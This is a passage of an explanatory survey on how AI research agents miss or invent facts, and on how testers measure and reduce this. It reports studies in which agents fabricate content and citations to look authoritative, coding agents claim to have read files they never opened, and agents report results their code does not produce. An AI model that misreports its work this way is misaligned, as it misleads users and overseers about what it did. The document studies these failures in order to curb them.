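One invented fact can lead to others. If an agent wrongly notes that a party has merged with a rival, it may stop looking for the party's leader and list the rival's leader for both. The list then has a wrong entry caused by a mistake many steps earlier.

Zhan and colleagues traced such chains in three agents by linking each error to earlier errors that implied it or that it built on. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. In Salesforce's agent, more than 40% of errors came in the last third. Replacing its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 on 20 questions barely changed the pattern, which suggests that how errors spread depends on an agent's design and not just its model.

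How much harm these chains do is less clear. The researchers describe a domino effect, but they found that no more than 1.8% of actions relied on an earlier fabrication. That count excludes claims that repeat or extend earlier false ones. But links between claims don't prove that one caused the other, since an agent could make two related errors after misreading the same page. A tester can get firmer evidence by correcting the early error in the agent's notes and rerunning the rest of the task.

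### Does grading teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also tries to explain why models still invent answers after post-training, which developers use partly to reduce invention. Ordinary accuracy scoring gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits it doesn't know. The researchers reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for such admissions. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contained invented facts. Developers who train and choose models to do well on such tests may end up favoring models that guess.

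Search doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess is still worth making when the search fails. The argument applies directly to single-answer questions in *DeepSearchQA*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version published in *Nature*.

The mathematics shows that guessing raises the expected score under these rules, but not how much of the invention in real models comes from grading. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that the cause lies in the architecture. In their view, a language model continues patterns in text and has no internal way to check whether a continuation is true. When its training text has little on a subject, it produces text that merely fits the pattern. Changing the rewards might make it say "I don't know" more often, but that answer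 would be another learned pattern, and the model would have no way to determine when it applied. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate invention, and report that a system comparing each claim with a structured database blocked every false answer.

That experiment shows that outside checking works when a reliable database covers the subject, but a research agent on the open web has no such database. The experiment doesn't show that incentives are unimportant. The claim that models have no usable sense of their own uncertainty also goes too far. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also describes a mathematical result that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Both can be true, since a model that can't avoid every error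 may still recognize many of its doubtful answers.

Naboulsi tested the incentive explanation more directly and got mixed results. Post-training was associated with a rise in made-up citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, and an automatic grader that looked only at surface features of the citations chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, because they cited more. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest on the questions where the incentive to invent was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may simply have been following the instruction to provide sources. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards for guessing and compare how often they invent citations.

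## Checking long reports that have no answer list

A research report can leave out facts or invent them just as a list can, but the tester has no answer key to compare it with and must first turn the prose into something countable. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the report into single factual claims.
2. Find the source for each claim.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim.
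4. Separately list the facts that a sound report had to contain, and count those that are absent.

The first three steps find unsupported claims, much as Zhan and colleagues do across an agent's whole run. The fourth finds omissions.

Suppose a report on the airport with 500,000 passengers a year makes 60 claims, and its sources support 54. Its precision is 90%. If the tester listed 20 necessary facts and the report contains 12, its recall is 60%. The two figures come from different counts, because many supported claims won't be on the tester's list. The method for dividing a list's lost F1 between missed and extra answers doesn't work here, so it is clearer to report precision and recall separately.

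### Splitting the report into claims

A sentence in the airport report might read, "The airport opened a second terminal in 2014, and hotel employment in the region rose 8% over the next five years because more tourists came." It contains four claims: the terminal opened in 2014, hotel employment rose 8%, more tourists came, and the tourists caused the rise in employment. The last is the easiest to overlook. As *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a summary can get all its names right and still go beyond its source by giving a plausible reason for an event.

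Software usually does the splitting, and its mistakes affect the final score. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, look for three kinds of mistake. The software may produce a claim that the sentence doesn't imply, leave a claim out, or drop context a claim needs. For example, "hotel employment rose 8%" without a place or period could match a page about a different region.

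Reports also contain many true statements that have little to do with the question, and these raise precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares methods for making language models more accurate. For methods that produce long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a second set of questions. Unless the tester filters out such claims, an agent can improve its score by padding the report with them.

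### Finding the source

The citation for a claim may be in an earlier sentence or at the end of a paragraph. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert-level reports, checks both cited and uncited claims. If a claim has no citation of its own, the method searches for one earlier in the report and labels the claim unsourced only if it finds none.

When several agents work on one report, the reference numbers can mislead the tester. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describe a system in which one agent plans the work, others research parts of it, and a writer combines their notes. Each researcher numbers its own references, so "reference 3" can mean a different page in each set of notes. The plan usually has no citations, so a statement the writer took from it may have no source.

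The tester also has to decide what to do with claims that have no citation. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) reports two figures:

- Citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with at least one link
- Claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

A report's score can depend heavily on whether claims without citations are counted. For *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes illustrated reports, the sources supported 94.6% of the claims with citations but only 73.8% of all claims, which implies that roughly 22% of the claims had no citation. An agent could score high on the first measure by citing only its safest claims. The *Wyvern* paper calls both figures "citation recall", but neither measures whether the reports left anything out.

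### Deciding whether the source supports the claim

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* labels each claim as supported, contradicted or insufficient. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, includes an example of a contradicted claim. An agent wrote that the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the authority's page on the case. But the timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November.

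A judge model can miss this kind of error because the claim and the page are about the same event. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* warns that automatic checkers may accept two sentences on the same topic even when their dates differ. A tester should have a person check some of the claims that contain dates or figures, including ones the judge accepted.

Saving money on the check can also introduce errors. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, a small model summarizes each page before the judge sees it. If the summary leaves out the sentence that supports a claim, the judge will probably wrongly label the claim "insufficient".

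Claims with several sources need a different rule. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) checks such a claim against each source separately and averages the scores. That works if each source is meant to support the whole claim. But if a report states that one airport grew faster than another and cites one page for each airport, neither page can support the comparison alone. The tester should first check whether the pages together support the claim, then whether each page contributes to that support.

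The result also depends on what the tester accepts as evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked claims in biographies against only the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Changing the evidence affected the scores more than changing the method did. Many of the rejected claims may have been true but absent from the article. As with extra answers in a list, a tester can check the pages the agent retrieved to see whether it invented a claim, and then use independent sources to see whether the claim is true.

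Different judge models can produce very different hallucination rates. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three judges assessed 916 answers under each of several conditions. They ranked the conditions in the same order, but the share of answers they marked as containing hallucinations differed substantially. As with lists, a tester should compare only rates from the same judge.

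Human checkers aren't fully reliable either. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, annotators agreed on 78% of claims. *DeepFact* (2026) found that experts with PhD-level knowledge were only 60.8% accurate when they checked report claims without assistance. It therefore includes a rationale with each label so that others can challenge and correct it. Testers can similarly record the passage behind each decision, so that a second person can review a disputed claim without starting again.

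Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that most of the work in checking a report is tracing each claim to a passage. They propose measuring this effort and treating it as part of a report's quality. A tester who can't check every claim can check a random sample. If a report makes 200 claims and 5 of 50 chosen at random are unsupported, the overall rate is probably about 10%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

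### Listing the facts a report needed

Checking a report's claims can't reveal omissions, because a report with ten supported claims and no others has perfect precision regardless of what it leaves out. The tester also needs a list of necessary facts and should write it before reading any of the reports, or the list will tend to follow what the agents found. For the airport question, the list might include the main studies of small regional airports, the size of the effect each one found, and the difficulty of separating an airport's effect from growth that would have happened anyway. The tester may also want to mark a few facts whose absence would change the conclusion.

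The list should include evidence against the likely conclusion. If an agent cites three studies that found an economic benefit and leaves out two that found none, its report can be misleading even if every claim in it is sound. For this reason, the measures Rasheed and colleagues propose include openly disclosing conflicting evidence.

Instead of writing an answer list, some testers decide how many claims a complete answer should contain. The F1@K measure gives full recall to any answer with at least K supported claims, whichever facts those are. K is often the median number of claims in answers from a group of models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows that changing the group can shift the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. The measure also can't show which facts are missing, so it is a poor substitute for a list.

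When testers have checked reports against lists of expected information, agents have left out much of it. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reproduces information recall scores for six commercial research agents from an earlier test, DeepResearch Bench II. The scores range from 33.1% for Perplexity's agent to 40.0% for OpenAI's, so all six missed at least 60% of the expected information. By comparison, *Deep FinResearch Bench* found that 10% to 20% of agents' claims could not be verified from their citations. The tests used different questions, and a demanding list will lower any agent's recall, but the figures suggest that omissions are at least as serious when agents write reports as when they produce lists.

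### When quality scores hide missing facts

Many testers have a judge model grade a whole report against a rubric, a set of criteria such as depth and clarity. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, shows what these grades can miss. Wu's audit method, ClaimProbe, splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It has four measures:

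- Hallucination: claims that the evidence doesn't support.
- Misattribution: claims credited to the wrong source.
- Citation hygiene: the quality of the citations themselves.
- Necessary-fact recall: the share of the necessary facts that the report includes.

Wu found that strong research systems could omit key evidence and misattribute claims even when their rubric scores remained stable. A reader who sees only the score could not tell that the report had become less complete.

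Results from another test suggest that an agent can meet most of the requirements for a report while citing its sources badly. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 100 report tasks with 419 checklist items covering structure, depth of analysis and factual grounding. MiroFlow passed 72.2% of the items in English, the highest share of any system, but its citation accuracy was only 22.7%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research passed 57.5% of the items and had a citation accuracy of 66.0%.

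Their overall quality score compares each report with one written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, so it is unlikely to reveal facts that both reports leave out.

Wu also built ClaimWriter, a program that replaces the part of an agent that writes the report. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from claims that remain linked to their sources. When Wu put it into three existing research systems and changed nothing else, hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, while overall report quality stayed largely the same. With changes of that size, a system that made 18 unsupported claims in every 100 would instead make 4 to 7, and one that included half of the necessary facts would include 60% to 85%.

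Since only the writer changed, many of the original errors must have arisen during writing. The agents left out facts they had found and included claims their evidence did not support. More searching would not have fixed either problem.

ClaimProbe measures recall against the evidence the agent retrieved, so it may not count facts the agent never found. To include those facts, a tester needs an independent list. ClaimProbe may also favor ClaimWriter somewhat, because Wu designed both and both treat a report as a set of claims linked to sources.

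Wu also tested how well reports could be updated when their sources changed. ClaimWriter carried the new facts into the revised report more often than the other update methods did, and it was more cost-effective. The links between claims and sources make updating easier because the program can find the passages that depend on a changed page.

### Scoring the findings before the report

A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by asking the agent for its findings as a list of claims. In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) argue that the defining feature of deep research is the breadth of searching and reasoning it requires, and that a long report is only one way to present the result. They score the claims by precision and recall, and include any sub-claims the agent needs to derive them.

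*Characterizing Deep Research* describes a test with 100 tasks on scientific topics and public events. In one type of task, the agent must find every research paper that uses all of a given group of datasets, and in another it must identify a flight incident from a description. The researchers wrote the questions by working backwards from published papers and public reports, so they knew the answers in advance.

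OpenAI's research agent had the highest F1 score, 0.55. Java and colleagues also worked out the smallest set of searches each task required and checked how many of those searches the agents made.

| Agent | Necessary searches made | Independent searches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.0% | 64 |
| DeepResearcher (open source) | 53.4% | 5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 52.0% | 25 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.8% | 24 |

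Java and colleagues conclude that breadth of searching is the bottleneck. But DeepResearcher ran about a fifth as many independent searches as Gemini and still made more of the necessary ones, so the choice of searches matters as well as the number. All four systems date from 2025, and current agents probably score higher.

Scoring findings this way is more objective than grading a report, and it separates poor research from poor writing. But it can't detect errors that an agent makes while writing, and Wu's results suggest there are many. For an agent that writes reports, the best approach is to score the findings first and then check how many reach the report intact.

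### What goes wrong in reports

Zhang and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO also classified failures in about 1,000 reports. Five language models read the records and proposed types of failure, which the researchers reduced to 51. Human experts then helped refine these into the 14 categories of a scheme called DEFT. The table shows each category's share of the recorded failures.

| Stage | Failure | Share |
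|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.14%) | Misunderstanding the request | 10.55% |
| | Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| | Analysis that is too narrow | 0.90% |
| | Rigid planning | 5.60% |
| Retrieval (33.10%) | Gathering too little outside information | 16.30% |
| | Handling information poorly | 2.26% |
| | Failing to combine information | 2.91% |
| | Misrepresenting information | 2.91% |
| | Failing to verify information | 8.72% |
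| Generation (38.76%) | Redundant content | 2.51% |
| | Poor structure | 2.26% |
| | Departing from the required content | 10.73% |
| | Lack of analytical rigor | 4.31% |
| | Fabricating content to appear rigorous | 18.95% |

The most common failure, accounting for 18.95% of recorded failures, was fabrication that made a report look more rigorous, such as professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual support. Zhang and colleagues call it "strategic content fabrication". The name suggests intent, but the reports show only that the content was unsupported and looked authoritative. The percentage does not measure how many reports, or how many of the claims in them, were made up.

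Fabrication may only appear more common than omission in these reports, because language models did much of the classifying and may have missed many omissions. In earlier experiments with medical notes and answer keys, language models used as judges were far better at detecting additions than omissions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that agents that gathered too little information were more likely to fabricate. This fits with agents inventing material to fill gaps, but the correlation doesn't prove it, since a weak agent might make both errors for other reasons.

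The categories fit new material reasonably well. The researchers coded 36 runs from two agents they had not used to build the scheme and needed no new categories. Human experts and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash also agreed closely on which of the three stages a failure belonged to. But the agents are from 2025, so the figures for how often each failure occurs may no longer hold, and the categories are more useful as a checklist of what to look for.

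### Claims about the agent's own work

Some claims have no web source because they describe what the agent did, such as an experiment it ran or the documents it read. The tester needs the agent's files to check these claims.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited agents that carry out a whole research project and write it up. The researchers drew 100 tasks from published science. They told each agent what was known and what remained unexplained, but withheld the published findings. Eight combinations of a model and a harness (the software that gives a model its tools) attempted every task, producing 800 runs averaging 92 steps each.

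Fei and colleagues found that many failures can't be detected from the finished report alone. An agent may report a result that its code doesn't produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never used. So they built a judge that can open the code, data and logs, run programs, and cite evidence for each failure. On 50 runs labeled by human experts, it found 80.7% of the failures the experts had identified, compared with 63.5% for a model that read only the transcript. Its findings also matched the experts' labels more often (85.4% against 70.2%).

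The researchers attribute the improvement to the judge's access to the files. That is plausible, but the judge also followed a detailed rubric, and an automatic quality check made it redo weak analyses, so the comparison doesn't show how much the files alone contributed.

The audit identified 45 patterns of failure, and the same ones recurred in all eight combinations, including those with the strongest models. Fei and colleagues trace them to a shared weakness, which is that agents don't reliably compare what they have written with what they found and revise it when the two disagree. They attribute this weakness to the models, not the harnesses. The combinations they tested give only limited support for that conclusion, because six of the eight used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model appeared in more than one combination.

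Agents can also misreport how much they have read. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 coding agents to review collections of code or text documents, then compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four-fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Users therefore got a misleading account in about half of all runs.

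Runs in which the agent left files unread and wrote a misleading report missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which it opened every file. These were coding agents reviewing files they had been given, so the rates may differ for agents that search the web. Even so, testers should count the studies an agent opened before accepting a statement such as "I reviewed all 40 studies".

### False citations

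Checking whether a cited source exists is quicker than checking whether it supports a claim, so it makes a good first test. *ReportBench* (2025), which asks agents to write academic surveys, distinguishes misstating a real source from citing one that doesn't exist. It gives an example of the second error from a survey by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which contained a made-up link. OpenAI's research agent made a subtler mistake. It referred to work by a researcher named Kulkarni, who had published on the subject, but the relevant paper was not among the survey's references.

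A false citation can accompany a true claim. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an agent correctly reported that the software company Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but the link it cited didn't work. The researchers looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, found no copy, and concluded that the page had never existed. The archive doesn't hold every page, so a missing copy is strong evidence but not proof that a page never existed. If the agent's trajectory is available, the tester can determine if the agent invented the link by checking whether it appears in anything the agent retrieved.

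In each of these tests, the researchers knew that an AI system had written the report, but outside a test it can be much harder to tell who made an error. In June 2026, the news site TechRadar reported that a report on AI from the accounting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI*). GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, warned that false citations were becoming more common.

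A false reference in a published report could come from a research agent, from a chatbot answering from memory, or from a person who garbled a real source while editing. Readers can't tell which without the drafts and logs. The KPMG case is therefore evidence that such errors can get through a large firm's publication process, but it doesn't show how often research agents make them.

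## Reducing missed and invented answers together

Searching more widely usually brings in wrong answers along with right ones, and filtering out wrong answers usually removes some right ones. Anyone choosing a method to improve an agent therefore needs to know how it affects both missed and invented answers, how much it costs to run, and whether it beat the same model doing the same amount of searching without it.

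### What a checker gains and loses

Suppose 100 items belong on a list. An agent finds 80 of them and adds 20 that don't belong, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. A checker then reviews the list and keeps 95% of the right items and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 76 right items and 4 wrong ones, so F1 rises to 0.84 although recall falls to 0.76.

The checker removed 16 wrong items and 4 right ones, which is a net benefit unless a missed item is more than about four times as bad for the user as an extra one. The cook with the allergic girlfriend should use the checker. The researcher who needs every vaccine trial probably shouldn't, because F2, which counts a missed answer as four extra ones, falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79.

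Searching more widely before checking can reduce both missed and invented answers. Suppose the wider search adds 10 right items and 15 wrong ones, and the checker is as accurate as before.

| List | Right items | Wrong items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First search, checked | 76 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Wider search | 90 | 35 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
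| Wider search, checked | 85.5 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The wider search alone doesn't change F1, but combined with the checker it has higher precision and recall than the first list. In practice, the checker may do worse on the added items, because items that take longer to find tend to have fewer sources.

### Splitting a list among parallel agents

A lead agent can search more widely by dividing the question among helpers. For the parties question, each helper could take one country. The helpers work at the same time, each with its own context, and send back only their results. A single agent has to keep everything in one context, where it can lose track of earlier findings or run out of room.

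Wong and colleagues ran the same models alone and with helpers. The table gives item-level results for three models, averaged over the English and Chinese questions. The last column adds searches and page visits.

| Model | Precision, alone → with helpers | Recall, alone → with helpers | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.4% → 68.6% | 55.3% → 60.5% | 12 → 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0% → 66.6% | 48.0% → 54.8% | 9 → 25 |
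| OpenAI o3 | 62.8% → 67.2% | 49.8% → 54.5% | 19 → 43 |

Helpers reduced both missed and invented answers, and reduced missed answers somewhat more. But the agents with helpers did two to three times as much searching, so a single agent that searched as much might have made some of the same improvement. Some of the gain may also come from fewer broken tables, which score zero.

Moonshot's "agent swarm" applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives an item F1 on *WideSearch* of 72.7% for the model alone and 79.0% for the swarm. According to the company's Kimi website, a swarm can have up to 100 helpers making 1,500 tool calls and finish up to 4.5 times faster than one agent. Moonshot published only F1 for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the swarm missed fewer answers, invented fewer, or both.

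The swarm and the single agent used the same model but did not do the same amount of work. Moonshot limits "critical steps", which count only the slowest helper at each stage, so ten helpers taking 20 steps each add 20 critical steps but do 200 steps of work. The single agent was also at a disadvantage on WideSearch, because Moonshot counted a task as failed if it outgrew the model's context. On BrowseComp, letting the single agent discard old material raised its score from 60.6% to 74.9%, while the swarm reached 78.4%. Most of the swarm's advantage on that test therefore came from avoiding a full context, which a single agent can also do.

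*InfoSeeker* (2026) reports a much larger gain on the English *WideSearch* questions. A single GPT-5.1 agent scored an item F1 of 35.7%, while a system with GPT-5.1 as manager and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as worker scored 75.2%. The baseline looks too weak for this difference to be a reliable measure of the gain, since the older o3 alone scored 60.0% on the same questions in tests by Wong and colleagues.

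Developers can also train an agent to delegate. In *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as both lead agent and helper. The lead agent could only assign tasks, to up to ten helpers at a time, and the helpers did all the searching. Every agent in a run received the same reward, based mainly on how well the final table matched the answer key. Xu and colleagues also trained a single-agent version on the same data, which lets readers separate the effect of training from the effect of having helpers.

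| Item F1 on *WideSearch* | One agent | Lead agent with helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| After training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Helpers added 11 to 12 points and training added 8 to 9, so the two gains were largely independent. Training also let the lead agent benefit from more helpers. The untrained model got worse with ten, probably because it couldn't reconcile their conflicting answers, while the trained one kept improving. The training took about 3,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Total effort again differed, since the single agent had at most 50 turns and the helpers together could take many more.

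The extra work can be out of proportion to the gain. In *WideSeek*, a separate project, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to create its own helpers. Its item F1 on their test rose from 7.4% to 12.9%, while its tool calls per question rose from about 10 to 274. An intermediate version, trained only on examples from stronger models, reached 11.4% with 122 calls, so the final stage of training more than doubled the calls for a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

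Splitting a question works best when its parts don't depend on one another. One helper can research Portugal while another researches Malta, but nobody can look up the party leaders until somebody has listed the parties. *ParaAgent* (2026) tested this on tasks that require several software tools. With models of the same size, running calls in parallel without regard to their order did no better than running them one at a time. An agent trained to run only independent calls in parallel had a success rate 12.2 points higher.

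A user who doesn't need a team of agents can have one agent send several queries at once. *W&D* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the share of parliamentary seats held by women in Northern Africa, according to UN data for 2021. When it sent queries in parallel, it compared several sources and chose an official UN report, but when it sent them one at a time, it used an unofficial database and got the figure wrong. Comparing sources this way mainly improves precision.

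### Training agents to search instead of guessing

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that small models search less than large ones, even though small models know less. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's runs searched 1.89 times per question, compared with 3.02 for the larger model.

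Part of the problem was the examples. The larger model sometimes answered from memory, and the small one copied the habit without having the knowledge. So the researchers kept only the runs in which the larger model had looked everything up, and removed those with phrases such as "I remember". A small model trained on these runs searched 2.47 times per question. Its score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, rose from 47.9 to 57.6 on HotpotQA and from 53.2 to 70.6 on Bamboogle, another test of multi-step questions. (The paper's abstract gives the HotpotQA gain over ordinary training as 15.3 points, but that is the gain over the untrained model.)

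The training was meant to make the model search more, and it searched about 30% more at the same model size. These are single-answer questions, so the score doesn't separate missed answers from invented ones. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, where the evidence is harder to find, the score didn't improve (10.1 before, 10.0 after), so searching more isn't enough when the queries are poor.

The researchers also tested whether a model could skip the search when it was confident. Letting the small model answer from memory the 5% of queries it was most confident about lowered its score by 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A large model can safely rely on memory more often, but it still needs to search when a user needs a source for every item.

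### Looking for evidence against a candidate

An agent that has found a plausible candidate tends to look for evidence that supports it. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, try to counter this with a second kind of agent, called a Falsifier:

1. A Searcher gathers evidence and proposes candidates.
2. A separate Falsifier takes each candidate and searches for evidence that it breaks one of the question's conditions.
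3. The Falsifier returns a verdict (reject, survive or uncertain), with its evidence, the conditions it couldn't settle, and suggestions for further searches.
4. The Searcher drops rejected candidates, turns unsettled conditions into new searches, and continues.

The fourth step distinguishes this method from a simple filter, because a rejection can lead the agent to the right answer. In one run, the Searcher had settled on Alibaba, but a Falsifier found that the company's listing year and two facts about its chief financial officer didn't fit. The Searcher then found the correct answer, VNET.

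Dou and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B before and after training the model to use it.

| Setup | *DeepSearchQA* F1 | *WideSearch* item F1 (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 62.6 | 53.9 |
| With Falsifiers, no special training | 63.3 | 64.3 |
| With Falsifiers, after training | 70.8 | 65.8 |

On *DeepSearchQA*, nearly all of the gain came from training, which suggests that the untrained model received useful objections but failed to use them well. On *WideSearch*, nearly all of it came from the new setup, though that may have little to do with falsification. The same change of setup raised the larger Qwen3.5-9B from 17.5 to 67.2 on *WideSearch*. Its starting score was far below the smaller model's 53.9, which looks more like a technical failure than poor judgement. The smaller model's ordinary setup may have had a milder form of the same problem.

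Dou and colleagues also removed the Falsifiers from the trained system, and its average score over five tests fell from 64.7 to 52.8. Both versions had the same budget, which makes this comparison fairer than most of its kind, though they may not have used the same amount. The model was also trained with the Falsifiers' reports, so removing them probably put it at a disadvantage. The full system uses a lot of compute, averaging about 64 searches and 8.7 million tokens per question. All the results are F1 or accuracy scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer missed answers and how much from fewer extra ones.

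### Checking the finished list

A user can also add a checker to an existing agent without training anything. *FineVerify* (2026) instructs its checker to run new searches for each statement that must be true of a candidate answer. The checker may use the agent's explanation to choose its queries but never as evidence, because the explanation may contain invented facts.

Checking an answer doesn't always require a new search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) compared checkers on 293 claims, using collections of documents in which the evidence was easy to find. A checker that retrieved passages once was right about 81%, 74% and 65% of the time on three sets of claims. Checkers that could decide to search again did no better, and one that chose its own tools did 7.5 points worse on the second set. So if an agent has saved the source page for each item, checking the items once against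 those pages is a sensible first step. The single-retrieval checker was still wrong about 19% to 35% of the time, which is a reason not to let a checker delete items on its own.

More searching can make a checker reject too much. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for detecting invented references, language models with five look-ups per reference caught 97% to 99% of the invented references but also flagged 43% to 48% of the real ones. A cautious tool based on fixed rules caught 82% of the invented references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones.

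The cautious tool has about the same error rates as the checker in the example, so it would raise F1 on the list of 80 right items and 20 wrong ones to about 0.85. The five-look-up checkers would remove nearly every wrong item but keep only about 44 of the 80 right ones, lowering F1 to about 0.61. These numbers are only a guide, because references are easier to look up than most list items.

The false alarms came from a rule that flagged a reference if any one database had no match for it. Flagging a reference only when several databases have no match produces fewer false alarms. *HALLMARK* also warns about look-ups that fail for technical reasons. OpenAlex, a large catalog, began requiring an access key in early 2026, and a checker without one could mistake the refusal for proof that a paper doesn't exist. A checker should record "look-up failed" and "no record found" as different results.

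Checking mainly helps reduce extra and invented answers, and it requires more searching. For reports, changing how the agent writes, as ClaimWriter does, can reduce omissions as well.

### Reporting gaps and declining to answer

Wong and colleagues asked an agent for the entrance fees of US national parks in June 2025. The agent found no fee for the Everglades but entered $15 in its table. If it had written "not found", the table would still have lacked the fee, but the user would have known to look it up.

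The same applies to items that a checker rejects. In the example, the checker removed 4 right items and 16 wrong ones. If it instead moved all 20 to a separate list with its reasons for rejecting them, a user could review the list and restore the 4 right items. Recall would return to 0.80, precision would stay at 0.95, and F1 would reach 0.87, but the user would have to spend time on the review.

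Training a model to decline is harder, because it can learn to decline instead of doing the more difficult work of searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for declining. When they trained the model without first showing it examples of good searches, a reward of just 0.05 led it to decline 99.9% of questions.

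They then made the reward depend on the question. If the model's earlier success rate on a question was p, the basic reward for declining was:

- Reward = 1 − p^γ

Here γ (gamma) is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes declining less attractive. With γ at 0.2, declining a question the model gets right 30% of the time gives a reward of 0.21, so trying is better. At a success rate of 5%, declining gives a reward of 0.45, so the model should decline. Another adjustment reduces the reward whenever the model declines more often than expected.

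The table converts the results at that setting into answers per 1,000 questions. Both models had first learned from examples of good searches.

| Result | No reward for declining | Reward that depends on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 552 | 529 |
| Wrong | 436 | 279 |
| Declined | 12 | 192 |

By declining more questions, the model gave up 23 right answers and avoided 157 wrong ones, so invented answers probably fell much more than missed ones rose. The comparison used the same model and training questions, though the researchers don't report whether the amount of searching changed. They warn that the method may lead a model to decline more often on subjects it knows poorly, such as minority cultures. On a list question, the model would then omit the small and obscure items first.

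These were single-answer questions. A model that declines to fill in one row of a list can keep working on it, and *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) suggests using the refusal as a signal to search again. When the researchers forced their model to answer questions it had declined, its accuracy dropped substantially, so it had been declining where its evidence was weak. They haven't tested the extra searches, but the idea is promising because the model could find the answer instead of inventing one or leaving the row blank.

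### An order of work

A user who can't retrain the model can still combine most of these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. Decide how many extra items would be as bad as one missed item. If the answer is well above four, have a person review whatever a checker rejects.
2. Tell the agent that it may write "not found", and ask it to save the page behind each item and to list doubtful candidates separately.
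3. If items are missing, find an official list of countries, years or categories and give each part to a separate helper. Merge duplicates before checking anything.
4. Check every item once against its saved page. Run new searches, including searches for contrary evidence, only for items that fail or that would do real harm if wrong.
5. Send the gaps and the unresolved candidates back for another search, and stop according to a rule chosen in advance.

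Before paying for a team of agents, it is worth comparing the team with a single agent that gets the same total number of searches, using a few questions with known answers. If the single agent does as well, the user needs to give one agent more searches rather than add agents. Training makes sense mainly for developers who run their own small models and have many similar questions to answer.
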